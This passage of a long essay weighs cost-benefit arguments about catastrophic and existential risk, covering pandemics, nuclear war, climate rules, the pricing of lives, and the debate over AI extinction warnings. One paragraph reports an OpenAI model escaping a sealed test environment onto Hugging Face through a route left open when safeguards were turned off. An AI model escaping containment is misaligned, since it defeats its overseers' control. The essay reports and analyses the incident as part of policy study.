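These percentages look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and, in the main version of his model, lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values a life at about 120 years of consumption by the time the danger arrives, and consumption and GDP start out equal in his model, so this reduction in risk is worth only about 0.4 years of GDP. The model seems to compare the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of only one year. If it counted the cost of all ten years, even the first dollar would return only about 40 cents, and the best amount to spend in the main version would be nothing.

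The case for spending on AI safety could survive this correction, depending on how much each dollar reduces the risk. Jones's main version assumes that spending a year of American GDP, about $31 trillion, would cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At that rate, a cut of 0.1 percentage points costs about $12 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion would achieve the same reduction, though across a wider set of dangers. Early spending on AI safety easily passes a cost-benefit test if it is anywhere near as productive as they think, but fails if it is only as productive as Jones assumes.

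### Weak estimates and uncertain remedies

The probabilities are the weakest part of these calculations. Ord, for example, gets his 10% for AI by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI within a century by a 20% chance that it then leads to catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley also count every full-scale nuclear war as killing five billion people, although Shulman expects less starvation after such a war than the estimate they cite does.

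They answer that the estimates need not be accurate, because often the risk only has to exceed some low value. If the package always removes the same share of the risk, it breaks even on their cautious inputs when the risk of catastrophe over the century is about 11%, instead of 17%, and on their preferred inputs when it is about 1%. Someone who puts the risk at 5% can therefore accept or reject the package, depending on the other inputs. Someone who puts it at 0.1% should reject the argument from global catastrophe, which leaves only the argument from ordinary pandemics.

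It is also unclear how far spending would reduce the risk. Parson pointed out that if no available measure can make a catastrophe less likely, the right amount to spend on prevention is zero, however terrible it would be. Shulman and Thornley concede that experts disagree about what their nuclear measures would do. Some spending could even increase the risk, for instance if it funds research into how a virus might become deadlier and the virus escapes.

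Doubt about whether a remedy will work lowers its expected benefit but does not eliminate it. If the package is equally likely to achieve nothing or to cut the risk by 0.5 points, the average cut is 0.25 points, and the package still passes the cost-benefit test. A government can also begin with research and cheap trials, and pay for more only if the trials work.

Even a package that passes a cost-benefit test may not be the best use of the money. If we count people everywhere, cutting the risk of losing five billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves five million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. That is cheap by the standards of American road safety, but it is at least 16 times Gates's figure for vaccines, so a philanthropist who could spend the money anywhere might choose vaccines first.

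### The paradox of doom

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that a higher risk of extinction can weaken the case for preventing it, because people care less about rewards they may not live to enjoy. Someone who cares about their descendants has less reason to discount future rewards for their own risk of death, since their children can enjoy the rewards instead, but extinction would kill the children too. If the population is stable and people care about later generations as much as their own, the model's discount rate equals the yearly risk of extinction, leaving aside any other reasons for impatience.

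When people accept that extinction is more likely, they should discount the future more heavily. This makes long-term investments look less worthwhile, including those in preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this could help explain why governments spend so little on reducing such dangers.

The effect is small at the risks discussed here. Even if every catastrophe in Shulman and Thornley's estimate meant extinction, a 1.85% risk over the decade would reduce a benefit arriving at the end of it by only 1.85%, from their $646 billion to $634 billion. The risk would have to reach 38% before this effect alone made the package fail a cost-benefit test. A higher risk also gives prevention more risk to remove, so the overall benefit could rise. The effect would matter more for a project whose benefits arrive in a century.

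Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe will work, because people can approve such a measure and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time. This exception is large, since few people would vote for a safety measure they expected to fail. The paradox is also a result about rational people in a model, and it includes no evidence on how voters respond to warnings.

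### When the living have something to gain

Counting only people who are already alive can favour taking a risk over being cautious. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building an AI far more capable than any human to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive today will die eventually, and if such an AI could greatly extend their lives, delaying it would also lead to deaths. He finds that for people now living, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Earlier work by Jones similarly found that fairly large risks from AI could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality.

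Bostrom does not endorse this conclusion outright. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue for counting only existing people as the correct view, though it might be part of a better one. But Shulman and Thornley leave out future generations, and with them a reason to refuse that gamble. A voter who cares only about people now alive could support all of Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures and still want AI companies to move quickly.

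## The case for putting present and proven harms first

If the US government funded Shulman and Thornley's package and no catastrophe followed, nobody could tell whether the spending had prevented one. People who put present harms first see this as a serious weakness. They would rather spend money where they can count the victims and check whether a policy is helping them.

### Why measurement matters

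Many American hospitals have used software from Epic, a medical records company, to warn doctors that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Researchers could discover this because hospitals record who had sepsis. Suppose a hospital has 300 cases a year and its software catches 100 of them. If the hospital changes the software and catches 200 the next year, it has good evidence that the change helped. If the number stays at 100, the hospital can try something else.

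Now suppose a policy halves the yearly risk of human extinction, from 0.2% to 0.1%. The chance of surviving the next 50 years rises from 90.5% to 95.1%. That is a huge benefit, but survival would be almost as likely if the policy had done nothing, so officials could fund a useless policy for half a century without finding out that it doesn't work.

Victims of present harms can also speak for themselves. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), the American lawyer Matthew Butterick counts 142 US lawsuits over AI companies' use of copyrighted works. The people suing can say what they lost, and a judge can order a company to pay them, which isn't possible for the victims of a disaster that hasn't happened.

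Work on present harms may also help with later ones. A regulator that investigates faulty medical software has to hire technical staff, collect accident reports and get the power to withdraw products. It would need the same staff, reports and power if a far more dangerous AI system appeared, and it would be better at using them after years of practice.

This is a strong argument, but it overstates the contrast between present and future dangers, because some present harms are poorly measured. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, argued that a focus on imagined future risks does a disservice to people whom AI already harms. They cited an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling, but added that AI's full environmental impact is uncertain because the necessary data are not public.

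People can also learn something about a catastrophe before it happens. In 2026 an OpenAI model got out of a sealed test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. In an article on AI fears, the science writer Philip Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blamed OpenAI's poor security. Engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. A company can close such a route and run the test again. The result will show whether one safeguard works, though not how likely extinction is.

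### Doomsday and the news

The argument about present harms is now most prominent in debates over AI. After the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in May 2023, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on the website fast.ai, replied that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It noted that Covid was still spreading and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. A few weeks later, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." The editors argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other to build AI and lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation.

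The argument returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Coxon's post drew more than 70 million views within a day, according to PBS News Hour. These warnings fall just short of a doom narrative because neither man said that extinction was likely, but Coxon did write that no other human activity was as dangerous as AI.

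Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longstanding critic of the AI industry, replied that AI was not going to kill everyone by 2030 and that a constant focus on such fantasies had made real problems worse (Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). But he also warned in October that AI would cost lives and that companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

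In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) also wanted urgent legislation, but against fraud, AI-generated child sexual abuse images, copyright violations and deepfakes that undermine democracy.

In an interview reported in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took a milder view. He said that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", but that he had a thousand other worries about things already on their way. He wants governments to encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and he wants more discussion of AI's possible benefits, such as a tutor for every child. A cost-benefit analyst would count these benefits too, since a child who isn't taught to read is worse off whether or not AI is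 the cause.

Between them, these critics make the following four claims. Someone could accept any one and reject the other three, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim about the warnings | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| They are false | Reasons to think AI could not, or would not, kill everyone |
| They are too uncertain to act on | Signs that nobody can estimate the risk well enough to guide policy |
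| They serve the people who make them | Investment or favourable laws that companies gained because of the warnings |
| They displace other work | A fall in money or attention for present harms because of the warnings |

### False warnings and uncertain ones

Marcus makes the first claim, at least about 2030. He doubts that machines want to take over the world and says that they are not yet superintelligent. Even if they were superintelligent and wanted to take over, he argues, someone would still have to explain how this would kill everyone, and he has never seen a convincing explanation. This is a good reason to doubt a confident prediction of extinction, because killing everyone is much harder than killing a great many people. The argument is weaker for later decades, since Marcus expects machines to become superintelligent eventually. In another post, which Talking Points Memo's *More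 Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes, he said that his disagreement with Coxon was partly about timing.

Narayanan and Kapoor made the argument from uncertainty in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. They pointed out that governments have to set priorities and don't spend much time worrying about alien invasions. Ball made a similar complaint about Hubinger's 10%, which he thought had no basis. Aryeh Englander, a reader of the newsletter, replied there that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary either.

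Narayanan and Kapoor also conceded that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late. Price and Connelly (2023) made this point central to *Nature and the Machines*, their reply to the *Nature* editorial. Huw Price is a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Matthew Connelly was its director. They argued that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms, for example, test many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending home one person with a serious heart problem could be fatal. If a test costs $200 and one patient in 100 has such a problem, the hospital spends $20,000 for each case it finds, and few people would call the other 99 tests a waste.

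The hospital, though, knows from past patients roughly how many will be seriously ill. Nobody has a record like that for AI, so the comparison shows why officials should not wait for proof, but they can't use it to decide how much to spend.

Price and Connelly's other example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed afterwards estimated the chance at about one in 100.

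Someone who favours proven harms could claim this example too, since the engineers had data on the seals. But it also shows the main limit of the argument from feedback. After the explosion, investigators could find the cause and NASA could change the design. Learning from mistakes also works well for sepsis software, because a hospital can correct the software after it fails. Nobody could make such corrections after human extinction. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) make the same point about a superintelligent AI in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, arguing that if it does threaten humanity's survival, people will probably get only one chance to respond correctly.

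### Who gains from the warnings

Marcus believes that a decade of warnings has made AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in more money each time someone says that AI could kill everyone. Ball suggests that alarm can help sell AI, since a technology that could end civilisation must be very powerful. He also cites the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who has argued that such claims can obscure real dangers, whether or not anyone intends them to. In a later essay for *Prospect*, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the AI industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate.

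Neither critic says Coxon was lying. Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith, and Marcus defended Coxon against personal attacks. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) therefore answers a different accusation, that companies invented the danger to raise their share prices or win helpful regulation. Alexander points out that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts outside the big firms are just as worried. This is good evidence against a plot, but it doesn't show that the companies gained nothing.

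Investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this rise than the warnings, because its success could have both attracted investors and made people more worried about AI. To show that Marcus is right, someone would have to separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the products.

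A warning may be true even if the speaker profits from it. Butterick dismisses the usual extinction scenarios as science fiction, and he also represents plaintiffs in eight of the copyright cases he counts. His professional interest in present harms doesn't make him wrong about them or about extinction. A speaker's motive matters more when listeners cannot check the claim. VandeHei and Allen admit that outsiders cannot check the warnings from inside AI companies, so it is reasonable to give those warnings less weight than published test results.

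### What the warnings displace

Mollick's argument does not depend on any of these claims about truth or motive. He could accept Hubinger's estimate and still think newspapers should write more about jobs.

Swoboda and colleagues found the claim that existential risk distracts from present harms "largely unsupported". They cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, and President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, but anyone can check these examples. A bigger problem is that the examples come from 2023 and 2024, so they cannot show what happened to other news after Coxon's post. We also can't tell from a list of laws which ones politicians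 would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. Experiments and long records of public attention are better suited to that question.

Some displacement is hard to avoid when the same people have to do both jobs, because a month an engineer spends on one may contribute nothing to the other. Swoboda and colleagues accept, for instance, that cleaning biased material out of an AI model's training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

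Whether that is a loss depends partly on what the warning leads people to do. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had not said what anyone should do about the danger. If the newspaper editor devotes her monthly investigation to Coxon's warning and readers are left frightened but with nothing to ask of their government, she has given up a story on fraud for very little. If the investigation leads to compulsory safety tests, it may have been her best choice of the year.

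### Measures that help in either case

Some policies reduce both present and future dangers. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor proposed that governments choose policies that would do more good than harm even if the existential risk turned out to be negligible.

Suppose a programme to secure hospital computers costs $10 million and prevents $12 million of damage from ordinary criminals. It is worth buying even if no AI system ever attacks a hospital. If the programme costs $15 million, preventing ordinary crime no longer justifies it, and the case depends on whether protection against a more dangerous AI is worth the remaining $3 million. People who disagree about extinction can therefore agree to buy the programme at $10 million and argue only about whether to buy it at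 $15 million.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a middle position of this kind in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society but think that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. A new drug, for example, still has to go through clinical trials, however quickly AI designs it. They want a broad range of defences and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

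They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which many predictions of rapid progress depend on, and they have begun to test it. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve. Present harms are easier to work on because people get feedback on their efforts, and these tests provide some of that feedback for a danger that is still mostly in the future.

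Other policies have much less overlap. A pause in training more powerful models would do little about the deepfakes that people can already make, so the case for it depends mainly on what future systems might do.

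## The case that some values cannot be put into one sum

An emissions cut, a stockpile of pandemic masks and a law against deepfakes do different kinds of good, and a cost-benefit analyst compares them by converting each benefit into money or deaths prevented. Some critics think the conversion itself is a mistake, because some things should not have a price and nobody can set the other prices neutrally.

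### Duties, and things that are not for sale

Steven Kelman, a Harvard public policy scholar then working at the US Federal Trade Commission, made the moral objection in *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981), an essay for the magazine *Regulation*. He imagined two close friends on an Arctic expedition. One is dying and asks the other to come back in ten years and light a candle there. The friend promises and tells nobody. Ten years later the trip would be a nuisance, and breaking the promise would not weaken anyone else's faith in promises, so the costs of going exceed the benefits. Someone who judges acts only by costs and benefits would have to say that going is wrong. Kelman thought that anyone who disagrees already believes in duties that don't depend on weighing costs against benefits.

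He did not treat duties as absolute. Doing good is itself a duty, and when duties conflict, people have to use their judgement. He also accepted that for most everyday decisions it is enough to ask whether the benefits exceed the costs.

The newspaper editor has duties of this kind. Suppose she could save 100 extra lives by printing that warming will end civilisation by 2040, a claim her reporter knows is false. An economist might reply that readers would find out and ignore the paper's later warnings, so the lie would lead to more deaths overall. That is probably right, but many people would think the lie wrong even if nobody ever found out.

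Kelman also argued that pricing something can lower its value. People say that a vote is not for sale partly to protect its value, and if someone kept asking them how much they would sell it for, some might start to think it was worth less. This is plausible for votes and friendship, but Kelman supported it with anecdotes. According to *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a report from the research institute Resources for the Future, American presidents of both parties since Jimmy Carter have endorsed putting a value on a statistical life. This has not obviously made Americans care less about dying.

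### The price of a life

In *Pricing the Priceless* (2002), the law professor Lisa Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman attacked the dollar value that officials put on a life, then about $6.3 million, or $6.30 for each one-in-a-million risk of death. They objected that nobody can buy the right to kill a person at any price. If a life has infinite value, they argued, a millionth of that value is infinite too.

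Taken literally, this argument would make every decision impossible. Someone who drives to the cinema accepts a small risk of death to see a film. If every such risk were infinitely bad, the drive would be as bad as the extinction of humanity.

Heinzerling and Ackerman have a better argument about where risks come from. By their figures, a day of skiing, a day of construction work and drinking about 20 litres of water at the old legal limit for arsenic all carried roughly the same chance of death. But people choose to ski, while a construction worker may need the wages, and nobody agreed to arsenic in the water. The two would therefore have the government deal with the water first. Climate change is more like the arsenic than the skiing, because a farmer in Malawi never agreed to other countries' emissions.

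The evidence for the price is also weaker than it looks. Economists often estimate it from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, but as Kelman pointed out, the people who take those jobs may have few alternatives or an unusual taste for risk. People may also want one thing as consumers and another as citizens. Heinzerling and Ackerman cite the philosopher Mark Sagoff, whose students opposed a ski resort in a nearby wilderness but planned to ski there if it opened. Similarly, a reader who often clicks on headlines about the end of the world may wish newspapers printed fewer of them.

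Heinzerling and Ackerman also object to discounting. At the time, the White House budget office told agencies to discount the value of a prevented death from the year the person would have died. If a rule removes a carcinogen today and prevents a cancer death in 20 years, a 7% rate cuts the current value of $14.2 million to about $3.7 million. Yet economists say the figure measures what people will pay for a lower risk, and people get the lower risk today.

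A defender of discounting could answer that most people would rather face a risk of dying in 20 years than the same risk next week. That preference is a fair reason to discount a person's own later death, but a poor reason to discount the deaths of people not yet born. At a discount rate of 7% a year, one death today counts as much as more than 860 deaths a century from now.

### What the standard method adds

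In *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2000), the economist Amartya Sen separated the basic idea of weighing costs and benefits from the assumptions that economists usually add to it. He broadly defends the basic idea, which is that people should state their reasons, judge actions by their consequences, and add up the gains and losses. He also thinks the consequences can include violated rights, so if a government jails dissidents, an analyst can count the violation itself as a cost. An analyst could also count a broken promise, which gives Kelman's explorer a reason to go back with the candle.

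The standard method assumes much more. Its users expect to rank every option against every other, they leave out rights and freedoms, and they value things by what people will pay. Sen wrote that with all these assumptions, the method is "not so much a discipline as a daydream."

Sen illustrates the problem with Buridan's ass, the donkey in an old story that starved between two haystacks. In his version, the donkey could not tell which haystack was better, but either was better than starving, so it should have picked one. The editor can reason in the same way. Suppose a climate investigation would prevent 50 deaths. An investigation of slanted news would prevent 20 deaths and leave 100,000 readers better informed. Reasonable people value that gain in understanding at anywhere from 10 to 100 deaths prevented. A fiftieth article on a famous danger would prevent 15 deaths.

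The news investigation is therefore worth between 30 and 120 deaths prevented, and the editor cannot say whether it is worth more than the climate one. But both are worth more than the fiftieth article at every value in that range, so she can drop that article and reasonably print either of the others.

### Whose dollars count

The standard method also gives every dollar the same weight, whoever receives it. Suppose average income is $60,000 in a rich country and $3,000 in a poor one, and the value of a statistical life in each is 200 years' income. A statistical life is then valued at $12 million in the rich country and $600,000 in the poor one. The rich country can spend $1 billion on either an emissions cut that would prevent 1,000 deaths in the poor country and 20 at home, or safer roads that would prevent 100 deaths at home.

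| What a dollar in the poor country counts for | Value of a life there | Benefit of the emissions cut | Benefit of safer roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (harm abroad left out) | $0 | $0.24bn | $1.2bn |
| $1 | $0.6m | $0.84bn | $1.2bn |
| $2 | $1.2m | $1.44bn | $1.2bn |
| $20 | $12m | $12.24bn | $1.2bn |

If every dollar counts equally, the roads pass and the emissions cut, which would save ten times as many people, fails. The bottom two rows use distributional weights, which count a gain to a poor person for more than the same dollar gain to a rich one. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, a dollar matters 20 times as much to someone with a twentieth of the income. Using that weight here gives the same result as valuing every life at $12 million. But the emissions cut comes out ahead at a much smaller weight, once a dollar in the poor country counts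 for more than $1.60.

Valuing lives by income is reasonable when the poor country is spending its own money. If it spent as though each life were worth $12 million, it would buy small reductions in risk with money that its people would rather spend on food. Weights also apply to costs, so if the poor country had to pay for the emissions cut, its $1 billion would count as $20 billion at the highest weight, and the policy would fail badly. Both points support Gates's complaint about climate rules that make poor countries poorer, but neither justifies counting deaths in the poor country for less when rich people's emissions cause them.

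Economists sometimes defend counting every dollar equally, no matter who gains or loses it, on the ground that the winners from a policy could compensate the losers. Sen replied that if the winners do pay, the analyst can simply count the payment, and if they don't, the fact that they could have paid doesn't help the losers.

### What an informed public is worth

Distributional weights help less with valuing an informed public or democratic self-government. Some of the harm from damaging these can be counted in deaths or lost income, as when false claims about a vaccine stop people from taking it. But suppose a government deceived its voters and then ran the country just as well as an honest one would have. Deaths and incomes would be the same, and most people would still say the voters had lost something. Sen makes a related point about freedom by comparing a person who fasts with one who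 starves. Both go without food, but only the one who fasts has chosen to.

An analyst could ask people what they would pay for a better-informed public, but such surveys can produce strange results. Sen cites one in which people offered about as much to save 2,000 migratory birds as to save 200,000. He thinks these surveys treat a shared good as if it were a private purchase like toothpaste, where what one shopper will pay doesn't depend on what others pay. How much a sensible person would contribute to cleaning up an oil spill does depend on what others will give.

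Misleading news can also change the values people use to judge it. Readers who have come to trust a slanted channel may be unwilling to pay anything for a more accurate one. Sen asks whether an analyst should judge a project that changes people's values by the old values or the new ones, and admits that he has no great solution.

### When officials leave a benefit out

Leaving a good without a price also has dangers, as recent American decisions show. In May 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies not to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless the law plainly required it. Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of its regulatory office, wrote in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025) that there would be "few to none" such cases. He also told agencies to consider only domestic effects where the law allows, which corresponds to the top row of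 the table.

The memo ended the use of a Biden-era figure of $190 per ton of carbon dioxide, as Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*. Suppose a project emits a million tons and has a net benefit of $100 million before climate damage is counted. At $190 a ton, it has a net loss of $90 million, but if emissions have no price, the net benefit stays at $100 million. Clark argued that such uncertain figures mislead the public when officials compare them with more concrete costs.

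The Environmental Protection Agency gave a similar reason when it stopped pricing the health benefits of cleaner air, in a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program (2026). The agency still estimates pollution in tons, and a spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that "not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering" the effect on health. The agency has said it will resume pricing these benefits once updated models meet "rigorous" standards, according to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026).

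Resources for the Future replied that cost estimates are uncertain too, and that the agency still put a dollar value on costs while discussing their uncertainty in six lines of its analysis. The missing benefits can be large. When the agency tightened its limit on fine particles, or soot, in 2024, it expected the change to prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032 and yield up to $77 in health benefits for each dollar spent.

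The agency also repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026 and for power plants in September. In *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026), economists at Resources for the Future estimate that these repeals, together with a proposed weakening of other limits on vehicle pollution, will cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. They estimate that the health and climate benefits lost through the two repeals are worth more than five times the savings.

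Kelman, Heinzerling and Ackerman also oppose putting a price on health, but they want governments to protect it in other ways. For example, the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set limits on soot that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the agency may not consider costs when it sets such limits. The Trump administration asked a federal appeals court to strike down the 2024 limit, partly because the agency's previous leaders had not considered the cost to businesses. The court refused in June 2026, so the limit remains in place for now (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*). The law gives people who breathe the air some protection even when nobody prices their lives, but without a law like this, a benefit with no price is easy to ignore.

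### Trade-offs that nobody writes down

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis answer that people make these trade-offs anyway. If officials approve a rule that saves 100 lives for $1 billion, they have in effect valued a life at $10 million or more. Kelman, who raised this example, replied that the officials may never have thought of the number, which only describes their decision afterwards. He is right about how they think, but if they also rejected a rule that would have saved 100 lives for $200 million, they let people die whom they could have saved for a fifth of the money. They would probably notice this only if they worked out the figures.

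Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation under Barack Obama, is a leading advocate of cost-benefit analysis. In *Some Costs & Benefits of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, he notes that its defenders see the alternative as regulation by dogma, intuition or interest-group power. His own case draws heavily on psychology, arguing that people frightened by a risk often forget to ask what the remedy will cost or what new risks it will bring. Another defender, writing in The American Prospect's *Choice Cuts*, says the method makes people with other agendas reveal them.

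Environmentalists can use cost-benefit analysis too, as the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argues in *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis*. Economists produced the estimate of 95,000 deaths in their own cost-benefit analysis.

Some defenders of cost-benefit analysis claim too much for it. One study concluded that the United States could save up to 60,000 more lives a year at no extra cost by moving money to the cheapest ways of saving them. Heinzerling and Ackerman found that part of the study's evidence was a list of pollution controls for paper mills that the government had never proposed, including one costing $99 billion per year of life saved.

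Adler and Posner make a more modest case for cost-benefit analysis in *Rethinking Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1999). They reject the traditional defence, that it adds up everyone's preferences as they stand, and treat it as a practical way to find out which policies make people better off. Matthew Adler has since argued for giving more weight to gains for poorer people. If an analyst publishes the weight, readers can change it. Someone who dislikes the result in the two-country example only has to decide whether a dollar in the poor country should count for more than $1.60.

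They cannot make that decision by calculation alone. It would also be unacceptable for the editor to print a prediction she knows is false, whatever weights she chose. But she still has to compare her three reporters' honest stories to decide which to print.

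## What changes when a harm would kill everyone and not only very many

Before the newspaper editor prints that a danger may end the world, she should ask her reporter what the scientists mean. They might mean that everyone will die, or that very many people will die early while humanity survives. These claims need different evidence. They may also deserve very different weight, because some philosophers think that killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone.

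### Five meanings of "the end of the world"

| What the speaker may mean | What they would have to show |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies | The harm reaches people everywhere, or leaves too few to survive and have children, and no defence works |
| Civilisation collapses for good | Governments and industry fail worldwide, and the survivors can never rebuild |
| Civilisation collapses and recovers | Governments and industry fail worldwide, but enough people, knowledge and resources remain to rebuild |
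| Large regions become unlivable | People cannot stay in particular places, even with protection they could afford |
| Very many people die early | The danger causes more deaths than would occur without it |

Extinction is by far the hardest of these to establish. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) points out in *Extinction of the human species* that people live in a very wide range of environments, and that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all of them and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to respond in time. By one estimate he cites, diseases that European colonists brought to the Americas killed 90% of the indigenous population, yet many of those peoples survived.

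Speakers often start by using "doom" to mean mass death and end by using it to mean the end of civilisation or of humanity. One group of scientists estimates that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, because smoke from burning cities would block the sun. About three billion people would still be alive, so anyone who predicts permanent collapse has to explain why the survivors could not rebuild, and anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would kill them. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, and another group of modellers expects much less smoke than the first group does.

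*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies the same standard to AI. Besides evidence that an AI system could cause severe disruption, a prediction of human extinction needs separate evidence for each of three further claims: that the disruption would spread worldwide, that every attempt to stop it would fail, and that nobody would recover.

The terminology makes it easier to confuse harms that would kill everyone with harms that would kill very many, since authors differ on whether "existential risk" covers only extinction. "Global catastrophe" is an even looser term. One definition that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites requires 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and another requires the deaths of 10% of the world's population. Covid met the first definition but fell far short of the second.

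Even a careful definition of existential risk can contain a disputed value judgement. *Democratising Risk* objects to defining the term by the value that humanity would lose, because this ties the subject to one group's idea of a good future. Two people who agree on how likely humanity is to return permanently to farming villages might still disagree about whether that would be an existential catastrophe, if one wants humans to settle other planets and the other likes village life.

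Some speakers may exaggerate because they think nobody will listen otherwise. In a column for *Scientific American*, the climate scientist Kate Marvel noted that film villains always try to destroy the whole universe, as if audiences would not care about anything less. She does not expect climate change to make humans extinct, but she calls it horrific and wants people to act on it.

### Parfit's comparison

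In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is clearly the best and extinction the worst. He asked which is greater, the difference between peace and the 99% war or the difference between the 99% war and extinction.

With eight billion people alive, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and extinction would kill another 80 million. If only deaths matter, the difference between peace and the 99% war is 99 times as large as the difference between that war and extinction. Parfit expected most people to judge the first difference greater, but he thought the second was much greater.

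His reason was that 80 million survivors could rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so nearly all of human history could still be ahead. Killing the survivors would prevent that future, including the art and science later people would have produced.

Suppose that a trillion more people would be born if there were peace, and that the 99% war would prevent 100 billion of those births because recovery would take centuries. If a life that never begins counts as much as a life cut short, the loss from the 99% war is about 108 billion lives. Killing the survivors as well would add 900 billion. Parfit's conclusion follows from these figures, but it depends on the survivors having a great many descendants and on counting people who would never exist.

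### Bostrom's expected-value argument

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, extended Parfit's reasoning to space. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10 trillion stars and that 10 billion people could live around each, for a total of 10²³ people. He estimated that more than 10 trillion potential lives are lost for every second that humans delay settling these stars. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

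Bostrom argued that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should put reducing existential risk ahead of everything else, even though these numbers seem to be a reason to develop technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay would lose only a little of that time, while extinction would lose all of it. If humanity has a billion years to use, a one-percentage-point better chance of getting to use them is worth a delay of 10 million years.

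Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom made the argument without space travel. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives for 100 years, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. He then supposed that someone could reduce existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, which is one in 100 million:

10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

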